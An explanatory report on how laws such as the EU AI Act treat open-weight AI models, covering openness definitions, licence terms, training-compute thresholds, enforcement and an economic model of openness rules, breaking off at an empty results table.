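# Regulation of open-weight AI models and its effects on open-source developers and customers

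## What open-weight models are and why laws treat them separately

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. A closed model's weights stay on servers run by its developer or a partner, and users can reach the model only through that company's service.

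Many AI rules depend on someone controlling a model after its release. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control by publishing it, and governments have dealt with this in different ways. The European Union's AI Act exempts some open models from some of its duties. In California, supporters and opponents of the safety bill SB 1047 argued for much of 2024 over whether it would end open releases. The White House's 2026 review of the most capable models has an exemption for open weights.

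### From the developer to the customer

In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the language model Kimi K2.5. Moonshot offers the weights on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, as dozens of files of 9.81 gigabytes each, with instructions for running them. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model themselves, which is called self-hosting, by downloading the files, installing one of several free programs and starting a server with a single command. The user's questions then go to their own machine, so Moonshot never sees them.

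Large open-weight models need a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters. Its successor, Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Few offices own machines that can run models this large, so many users buy access from a hosting company that runs the weights in a data centre.

Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, is one of the firms that adapted Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the company compared several base models, chose Kimi K2.5 and trained it further into a coding model named Composer 2. This is fine-tuning in the broad sense. Cursor first trained the model on a large body of text, most of it code. It then gave the model programming tasks in simulated sessions of its editor, scored several attempts at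 each task and adjusted the weights towards the better attempts. This second stage changed the full set of parameters, which requires access to them.

Cursor built Composer 2, a closed model that customers use inside its product, on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi. Customers did not learn this from the launch announcement. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Cursor confirmed it only after users spotted references to Kimi. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

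Another way to reuse a model is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Cursor did this on a small scale within Composer 2. To make the model faster, its engineers added layers that guess several tokens ahead (a token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word) and trained these layers to match the probabilities the main model gives to every possible next token. Anyone who has a model's weights can compute all of these probabilities. A developer can also distill a closed model using the text it returns to customers, though this text provides less information. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, described a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to this method, which several of them deny.

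### Degrees of openness

The word "open" covers releases that differ a good deal. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) published a non-binding scale with four classes:

| G7 label | Weights and code to run the model | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Published | Published | Published in full | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Published | Published | Published, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible; then a detailed description | Open source |
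| Open Weights AI | Published | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Published | Not required | Not required | Restricts use |

The ministers' glossary defines an open-source licence as one that permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution without restrictions. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* points out that many people call any downloadable model open-weight, whatever its licence. This looser sense is the useful one for questions of recall and monitoring, because a licence does not change what someone with the files can technically do.

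Moonshot's licences have become more restrictive. In July 2025, it released Kimi K2 under the permissive MIT licence with an added condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue must display the model's name. Kimi K3's licence keeps that condition and adds another for hosting companies. A firm that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months, needs a separate agreement before any commercial use. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions, so a bank that runs Kimi K3 only for its own staff needs neither to display the name nor to sign an agreement. These terms make Kimi K3 "Weights Available AI" on the G7 scale.

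The strictest test in common use comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its Open Source AI Definition, completed in late 2024, requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. They must also receive the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Weights alone do not meet this test. The Open Source Initiative argues that people who have only the weights can fine-tune a model but cannot repeat its training or find out where a bias entered. Kimi K2.5 fails the test because its weights are published but its code repository contains no training code, according to the European Open Source AI Index's entry *Kimi K2.5*.

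The most disputed feature of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI is that it does not require developers to share all their training data. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Initiative defends this choice with the example of medical AI, where the law may allow a developer to train on patient records but forbid sharing them. It argues that requiring complete data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that there are still strong arguments for treating training data as the counterpart of source code. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit research groups, passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

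The definition a legislator chooses can greatly change how many models a rule covers. In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, the analyst firm RedMonk sorted 68 prominent models by the G7 scale. It classed 28 as closed, 20 as "Open Weights AI", 20 as "Weights Available AI" and none in either open-source class, having excluded OLMo and Pythia as insufficiently competitive. An exemption for fully open-source AI would have covered none of the 40 downloadable models in the sample. A rule based only on the licence on the weights would have covered half of them, and one based only on whether people can download the weights would have covered all 40.

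Licence terms are also a weak way to control use. Copyright may not protect weights, which Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation described to TechTarget as "basically data". Even if it does, licences are difficult to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

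### Control after release

Open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, because nobody can recall published weights. If Moonshot deleted Kimi K2.5 from Hugging Face, everyone who had already copied the files could keep using and sharing them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this makes harm harder to limit if someone discovers a dangerous ability after release.

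The developer of an open-weight model also cannot monitor users or cut them off. Requests to a closed model pass through its developer's servers, where the company can log or filter them, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. A person who runs an open-weight model at home can switch off any filter around it, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains, and can fine-tune away the refusals that the developer trained into it. Özcan and colleagues add that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards without standard tests detecting it. How much misuse has followed is contested.

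Once a publisher releases a model's weights, it cannot fully monitor for misuse, ban abusive customers or withdraw a faulty model. Legislators can impose duties before release, such as mandatory testing, or place them on the firms that run and adapt the model. They can also exempt the publisher from duties it cannot perform, or ban publication.

Some control over the use of open-weight models remains after release, at least for the largest ones. People who cannot afford the specialised chips needed to run these models depend on a hosting company, which can log and block requests much as the developer of a closed model can. But a customer refused by one host can try another, or rent hardware and run the model without a host's filters.

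The same two properties benefit users. A firm that holds a copy of the weights can keep using the version it has tested indefinitely, whereas the developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it. The firm can also process confidential data on its own machines. *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, from PYMNTS, gives the example of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, which turns recorded calls into text on a single graphics chip, so a bank can keep the recordings in-house. A firm can also modify the model, as Cursor did, and can change supplier without changing model. Willison found seven companies already offering Kimi K3 on one marketplace when the weights came out.

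Some benefits of open weights reach people who never run a model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), open weights distribute power, reduce single points of failure and make safety research easier. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also lists outside scrutiny, but says the benefits depend on how much the developer shares besides the weights. Removing the risk while keeping these benefits is hard, because a developer able to cut off criminals could also cut off legitimate customers such as banks.

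### Training compute as a legal threshold

To regulate only the most powerful models, several legislators have set thresholds based on training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", a label that brings additional duties.

Engineers estimate the figure with a short formula:

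FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. The training program then works out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about 4 more.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

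6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is 63 per cent of the EU's threshold. The same model would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those active parameters. Kimi K2.5, for example, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token. If it were trained on 15 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only to match the example above, its training compute would be 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP and place the model far over the EU's threshold.

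Derivative models raise the question of whose compute counts. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. If the base model took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, Cursor would have added about 8.6 × 10^24, for a total of about 1.15 × 10^25. The finished model would then have crossed 10^25 FLOP even though neither company used that much compute by itself.

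A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can work out before training whether a model will cross it. But compute is a proxy for capability, and the relation between the two changes. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Distillation also lets a developer obtain part of a larger model's ability without repeating its training. A fixed threshold will therefore miss more and more models with abilities that once required crossing it.

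### Who publishes the leading models

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. These companies include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen series) and Z.ai (the GLM series). The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in early November 2026. The leading American laboratories keep their best models closed, though OpenAI published open weights in 2025 for the first time since 2019. Amazon released the strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026.

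Two days later, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trailed closed ones. He took each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until the next release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. In Raschka's earlier cases, the lag at release did not narrow steadily. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

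Other measurements give longer lags, depending on what they test. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the first part of 2026 on its own combined index. Its *Open-weight models* includes an October 2025 estimate of about three months and an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities alone. The cyber estimate matters more to a regulator worried about hacking than any general average. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. One possible reason is that public questions end up in training data, in which case the general indices may overstate how capable open-weight models are. All these figures leave out models that closed laboratories have built but not released.

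The gap may be growing again. Tom's Hardware reported that new defences against distillation and tighter American controls on renting chips to Chinese firms could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

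## The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose AI models inside them. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many systems. The Act has one open-source exemption for systems and another for models, and the one for models matters more to companies that publish weights.

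Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates in 2026 for the guidelines. These are probably a mistake rather than a sign of a new version, because the rules Mayer Brown describes match the 2025 text, and the Commission's official publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the date as 18 July 2025.

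### Open-source AI systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems with free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk or subject to the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50, as Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains. Article 5 bans practices such as social scoring. Article 50 requires chatbots to be identified as AI and deepfakes to be labelled. The high-risk category includes software for sorting CVs or scoring credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

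These exceptions cover most of the systems on which the Act places any duties. An open-source program for sorting CVs has to meet the same high-risk rules as a commercial one, and an open-source chatbot has to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The exemption mainly helps developers of low-risk software, who would have few duties under the Act anyway. The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls the exemption surprisingly limited, and the French consultancy inno3, in *Open Source and AI*, considers it largely a formality.

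### Which models and developers the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its ability to do many different tasks, which is hard to measure. The European Commission therefore uses training compute as an indicator. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. A model with one billion parameters reaches that figure at about 17 trillion training tokens, using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. The Commission changed its proposed figure after a public consultation. Several of the smaller models among its original examples were university and non-profit research projects, which it did not consider typical of the models the Act should cover.

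The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, which would seem to leave out specialised open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe. The rules can also cover a model below the threshold if it is unusually versatile.

The duties fall on the model's provider, which is whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it. Uploading a model to a public repository as part of a commercial activity counts as placing it on the market. The provider is then the developer rather than the company that runs the repository, so Moonshot, not Hugging Face, is the provider of Kimi K2.5.

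A developer can avoid becoming a model's provider by clearly ruling out any distribution or use of the model in the EU. If another firm builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that firm becomes the provider.

### The four duties and the exemption

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

- write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, keep it up to date, and give it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
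- give information to downstream developers who want to build the model into their own systems, so that they understand what it can and cannot do and can meet their own legal duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting copyright holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a summary of the content used for training, based on the AI Office's template.

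Article 53(2) lifts both documentation duties for open-source models, but their providers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. A provider based outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. Article 54(6) lifts this duty for open-source models as well.

The exemption spares publishers from writing documentation for authorities, which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, has to describe the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The Commission's reason is that a published model is already fairly transparent. Weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright, however, so the duties on those subjects still apply. These duties need not be a heavy burden. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five published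 training-data summaries in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, and four passed, including some by small open-source teams.

Customers who build on an exempt open-source model are entitled to less information about it than customers who build on a closed one. A bank that builds a product on a closed model, for example, is entitled to documentation about the model, including information about the training and test data. The publisher of an open-source model must still make some information public to qualify for the exemption.

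### Which releases qualify

To qualify for the exemption, a model must have a free and open-source licence, its publisher must not charge for it, and certain information about it must be public. The Act does not require the publisher to release the training code or data, so its criteria are much easier to meet than those in the Open Source Initiative's definition, and closer to those for the G7's "Open Weights AI" class.

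The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. If it withholds any of these rights, the European Commission does not consider it free and open-source. The publisher may require credit and may require people who redistribute the model to keep the same or comparable terms. It may also verify users' identities for security, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

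- a limit to non-commercial or research use;
- a ban on redistributing the model;
- restrictions that start at a certain number of users;
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for some uses.

Kimi K3 does not qualify under this test because large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot. The older Kimi K2 is harder to classify. Its licence requires products to display the model's name, which is a form of credit, but only if they have very many users or very high revenue. In RedMonk's survey, about half of the prominent downloadable models met the G7's similar licence standard, which suggests that about half could pass this test too.

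The Commission allows a licence to forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria that do not single out particular groups of users. A licence could probably forbid using a model to attack power stations, but it could not forbid competitors from using the model.

The rule against charging covers more than a price on the download. The exemption is lost if:

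- academics use the model free but companies pay;
- users have to buy support or maintenance to get access;
- the model is available only on the publisher's own website, and that site charges for access or shows paid advertisements;
- users have to hand over personal data for any purpose other than the model's security.

The exemption is open to businesses as well as non-profits. A company can publish a model free of charge and also sell optional support, extra tools or a premium version with more features.

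Finally, the publisher must make public the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information must cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and what a developer needs to build it into a system. Non-exempt providers must give downstream developers much of the same information, so in practice the exemption removes less of that duty than Article 53(2) suggests. It mainly removes the requirement to provide information about data.

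### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and it would be impractical to treat everyone who does as a new provider. The European Commission treats them as providers only when their modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It considers the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute an indicator of such a change.

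If a firm cannot find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A firm that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data it added.

The Commission expected few firms to pass the one-third threshold at first, but Cursor says its own training of Composer 2 took about three times as much compute as training the base model, or about nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is the provider of the modified model under this test, and it gets no open-source exemption because Composer 2 is closed.

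The guidelines also require a developer who starts from existing weights to count the compute that went into them towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. In the earlier illustration with Composer 2, this would put the finished model over the threshold. A developer who distills a larger model must count the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore stay far below the threshold even if the larger model is far above it.

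Fine-tuning away a model's refusals takes very little compute, so it would fall below the one-third threshold even though it might well count as a significant change under the Commission's general test.

### A worked example

Suppose a company outside the EU publishes the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It is a general-purpose AI model because it generates text and took well over 10^23 FLOP to train. Its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, and would be even if the true figure were 30 per cent higher, the margin of error the Commission allows. If the licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model, the company must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and cooperate with the Commission if asked.

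A second firm now fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens. Its compute is

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

The threshold for becoming a provider of the model is a third of the original compute, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 5,000 times the compute the firm uses. The firm would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach it, so none of the model duties apply to the firm.

If the publisher had kept its parameter and token counts secret, and the firm could not estimate the compute in any other way, the limit would drop to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The firm would then reach it at about 79 billion tokens, still far more than it used. Openness about training therefore lets downstream developers use more compute before they reach the limit.

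The fine-tuning firm may still have duties for the product it builds. If the product is a chatbot, the firm has to tell users that it is AI. If it is a tool for screening job applicants, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027.

If the publisher changes its licence so that companies with more than a certain number of users need its permission, the model no longer qualifies for the exemption. The publisher must then prepare both sets of documentation and appoint a representative in the EU. The fine-tuning firm gains a right to information about the model, but may lose the right to use the model if the firm has enough users to need permission.

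Alternatively, the publisher could keep the open licence and train the model further. The Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model, so the compute from all the training is counted together. After about 8.8 trillion more tokens, the total would pass 10^25 FLOP, and the model would lose the exemption even though its licence is still open.

| Publisher's duty | Open licence, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Licence bars some users, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Any licence, above 10^25 FLOP |
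|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for downstream developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission and Article 55 duties | No | No | Yes |

The fine-tuning firm does not become a provider in any of these cases.

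### Open models with systemic risk

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

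A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will do so, which can be before training starts. In addition to the ordinary duties, the European Commission lists four that come from Article 55:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
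- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

Meta's Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, is above the systemic-risk threshold. The German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that the model's training used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply because it released the model before 2 August 2025. Under the one-third rule, another firm could add up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of its own training, more than the threshold itself, before the indicator made it a provider.

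It is harder to tell which newer models exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because total parameter count is a poor guide to training compute. Kimi K2.5 has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3 405B, but it activates so few of them per token that it would reach the threshold only after about 52 trillion training tokens.

A provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not belong in this category, but it must show, for instance with benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. This could help publishers of open-weight models, whose best releases trail the leading closed models by some months, but they bear the burden of proof and the duties apply while the Commission decides. A provider cannot use its safeguards as grounds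 for leaving the category, because the Commission counts them as a way of meeting the duties.

### Meeting the duties after publication

Under the Act, providers are expected to manage systemic risk for as long as a model is in use. They can do this only partly once a model's weights are public.

Evaluation is the easiest duty to continue, because the developer still has the model and can test it whenever someone discovers a new way to misuse it. Outside researchers can do the same without asking for access. The developer can also report incidents, but it has no logs from other people's machines and will learn of many incidents only from the press, customers or the authorities.

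Reducing risk is much harder, because the developer can publish a safer version or a warning but cannot make anyone switch. Protecting the weights against theft becomes pointless, since anyone can download them.

The main guidance on these duties is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies have to explain what else they do to comply, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

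The Code's security commitments, which are meant to prevent a model's theft, end when the developer makes its parameters available for download. They also do not apply to a closed model that is less capable than some model already available for download, since stealing it would give a thief no new capabilities. So one company's open release can reduce its competitors' security duties.

For other risks, the Code focuses mostly on decisions made before publication. It suggests measures such as staged access, in which a developer first offers a model to vetted users and widens access as it learns how people use the model. The developer can withhold the weights during this period. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the release strategy and the possibility of removing safeguards both affect how much systemic risk a model poses. A developer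 who plans to publish weights would therefore have to test both the original model and versions modified as a hostile user might modify them.

This approach is workable, but staged access can reveal only the problems that appear in ordinary use, not what people will do once they can retrain the model. If tests show an unacceptable risk that the developer cannot train away, the only reliable measure left is not to publish the model.

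Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, left the exemption for open-source models unchanged. The Council, which represents the member states, approved the package on 29 June 2026 (Pala 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*), and it took effect on 27 July. The Commission's current text of Article 53 is updated for the Omnibus and marks no changes to that article. According to the law firm WSGR, the Omnibus also did not delay the start of enforcement against model providers.

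Developers who build products on open models got more time to comply. The rules for most high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI safety components in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also added a ban that could affect open image generators. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed to produce such material and, as Mayer Brown explains, systems placed on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The open-source exemption for systems does not apply because the ban is part of Article 5. It is unclear how authorities and courts will judge what is "reasonable" for a downloadable model, whose users can remove the safety measures.

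### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore 15 million euros for any company with a turnover below 500 million, which is a serious threat to a small laboratory that publishes its models free of charge.

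The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, or order its withdrawal or recall. This would work almost immediately for a closed model, but a recall cannot remove the copies of an open-weight model that others have already made.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal talks with companies as its preferred first step. The Commission nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information within weeks, probably on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers and saw the process from their side, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An article on the legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late for the first requests because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*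 (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that they had reached more than 30 companies.

Some of the requests concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models after release, and others concerned copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, the Commission sent the copyright and training-data requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in the informal talks. Borak gives the same number for all the requests, so it is unclear whether that number includes the developers asked about safety. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. Arab 48 reports that some were Chinese, and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

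Open-source publishers can face the same questions about training data as other publishers, because the exemption does not remove the duty to publish a summary of that data. Shortly before the requests went out, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 published summaries and about 20 overdue ones.

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can require even an exempt provider to supply existing documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The provider does not have to keep a technical file ready in advance, but it may have to compile much of the same information if the Commission asks.

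## An economic model of how the legal definition of open source affects release

A legislator who exempts open-source models has to decide how much a developer must publish to qualify. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models this decision mathematically as a game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. The formulas below come from the paper's first version, *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025). Its numbers are illustrative, not drawn from market data.

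### Players and moves

The players are a regulator, a developer that has already trained a general-purpose model, and a specialist, a firm that fine-tunes the model for one field. A single number, ω, measures openness. When ω is 1, the developer publishes every component and restricts no uses. When ω is just above 0, the model is released but fully closed, and when ω is exactly 0, the developer does not release it.

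1. The regulator announces a threshold θ, the openness at which a model counts as open source, and a penalty p for models below it.
2. The developer and the specialist agree on δ, the share of revenue that the developer would get from a fully closed model.
3. The developer chooses ω.
4. The specialist improves the model from its initial performance α₀ to a final performance α₁.

The penalty represents any burden that falls only on developers of non-exempt models. In the EU, this is mainly the work of writing documentation and appointing a representative, rather than a fine.

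### Payoffs

Total revenue from the product equals its final performance, α₁. The developer's payoff is

[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p (the last term only if ω < θ)

The first term is the developer's income. Opening the model reduces what the developer can charge for, but brings a reputational gain of ε per unit of performance. The second term is the cost of documenting and releasing the model. The third is the cost of running the model for customers, which falls with openness because users run more of it themselves. Here, c is the running cost per unit of performance.

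The specialist's payoff is

[1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

The specialist keeps the revenue that the developer does not take, and pays for fine-tuning and its own share of the running costs. The cost of fine-tuning rises with the square of the improvement and is divided by ω, so a nearly closed model is prohibitively expensive to improve.

### Solving the game

The solution starts from the last move. The specialist improves the model until a little more performance would cost as much as it earns:

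1 − δ(1 − ω) − 2(α₁ − α₀)/ω − cω = 0

Rearranging gives

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2

The bracketed term is what the specialist keeps from each unit of revenue after running costs. When c is at most 1, this term cannot be negative, so the specialist always takes part.

The developer anticipates this response. Writing k for δ − c, its margin on a closed model, and substituting the specialist's choice into the developer's payoff gives

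[k + (ε − k)ω] × [α₀ + ω(1 − δ + kω)/2] − α₀ω − p (the last term only if ω < θ)

Apart from the jump at θ, this curve can peak only where its slope is zero:

(3/2)k(ε − k)ω² + [(ε − k)(1 − δ) + k²]ω + (ε − k − 1)α₀ + k(1 − δ)/2 = 0

This equation corrects a sign error in the first version of the paper. The developer compares its payoffs at the equation's solutions, at θ, at full openness and at almost no openness, and chooses the level with the highest payoff. If every payoff is negative, it does not release the model.

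The last two terms give the value of a first small step towards openness. The gain from the specialist's improvements, k(1 − δ)/2, does not depend on how good the model already is. The other term, which covers lost revenue and release costs, is normally negative and becomes more so as α₀ rises. Developers of strong models therefore have more reason to stay closed.

Finally, the two firms agree on δ, knowing what will follow. Qiu and colleagues mainly use Nash bargaining, which selects the share that maximizes the product of the two firms' payoffs. They find this share by numerical search.

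### When the definition changes what a developer releases

A developer just below θ pays the whole penalty, and one at θ pays nothing. A developer that prefers to stay closed will therefore move up to θ only if

p > (payoff when closed, before the penalty) − (payoff at θ)

- If the penalty is below this cut-off, the developer pays it and stays closed. A somewhat higher penalty then makes both firms poorer, because they renegotiate the revenue share, and the model is no more open.
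- If the penalty is above the cut-off, the developer opens the model exactly to θ. Raising the penalty further changes nothing.
- A stricter definition increases openness as long as the penalty stays above the cut-off, which can rise with θ. Once the cut-off overtakes the penalty, the developer closes the model again.
- If the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the developer may withdraw from the market.
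- If the developer would have exceeded θ anyway, the rule has no effect.

Qiu and colleagues give a shorter formula for the cut-off, p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁. This formula assumes the same final performance whether the model is open or closed, although the specialist improves an open model much more than a closed one. Comparing the two payoffs directly avoids this problem.

A rule's effect on the two firms depends on the model's initial performance. For a weak model, some rules leave both firms better off, because the specialist's improvements are large compared with the revenue the developer gives up. For a strong model, a rule can at most move income from the developer to the specialist.

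### A worked example

Qiu and colleagues consider a weak model with α₀ = 0.1, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. Without regulation, the developer keeps the model closed, the firms agree on δ = 0.53, and each earns about 0.048.

The regulator now sets θ = 0.6 and p = 0.05, and the firms agree on δ = 0.97. If the developer opens the model to 0.6, final performance is

0.1 + 0.6 × [1 − 0.97 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 0.6]/2 = 0.2746

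The developer's payoff is

(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.4) × 0.2746 − 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.2746 × 0.4 = 0.0575

If the developer stayed closed, it would earn (0.97 − 0.05) × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.042. It therefore opens the model, and the specialist earns 0.109. The cut-off penalty at this revenue share is 0.092 − 0.0575, or about 0.034. The shorter formula gives 0.195 and wrongly predicts that the developer stays closed.

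The same equations show what happens under other rules:

| Threshold θ | Penalty p | Openness chosen | Developer's share δ | Final performance | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
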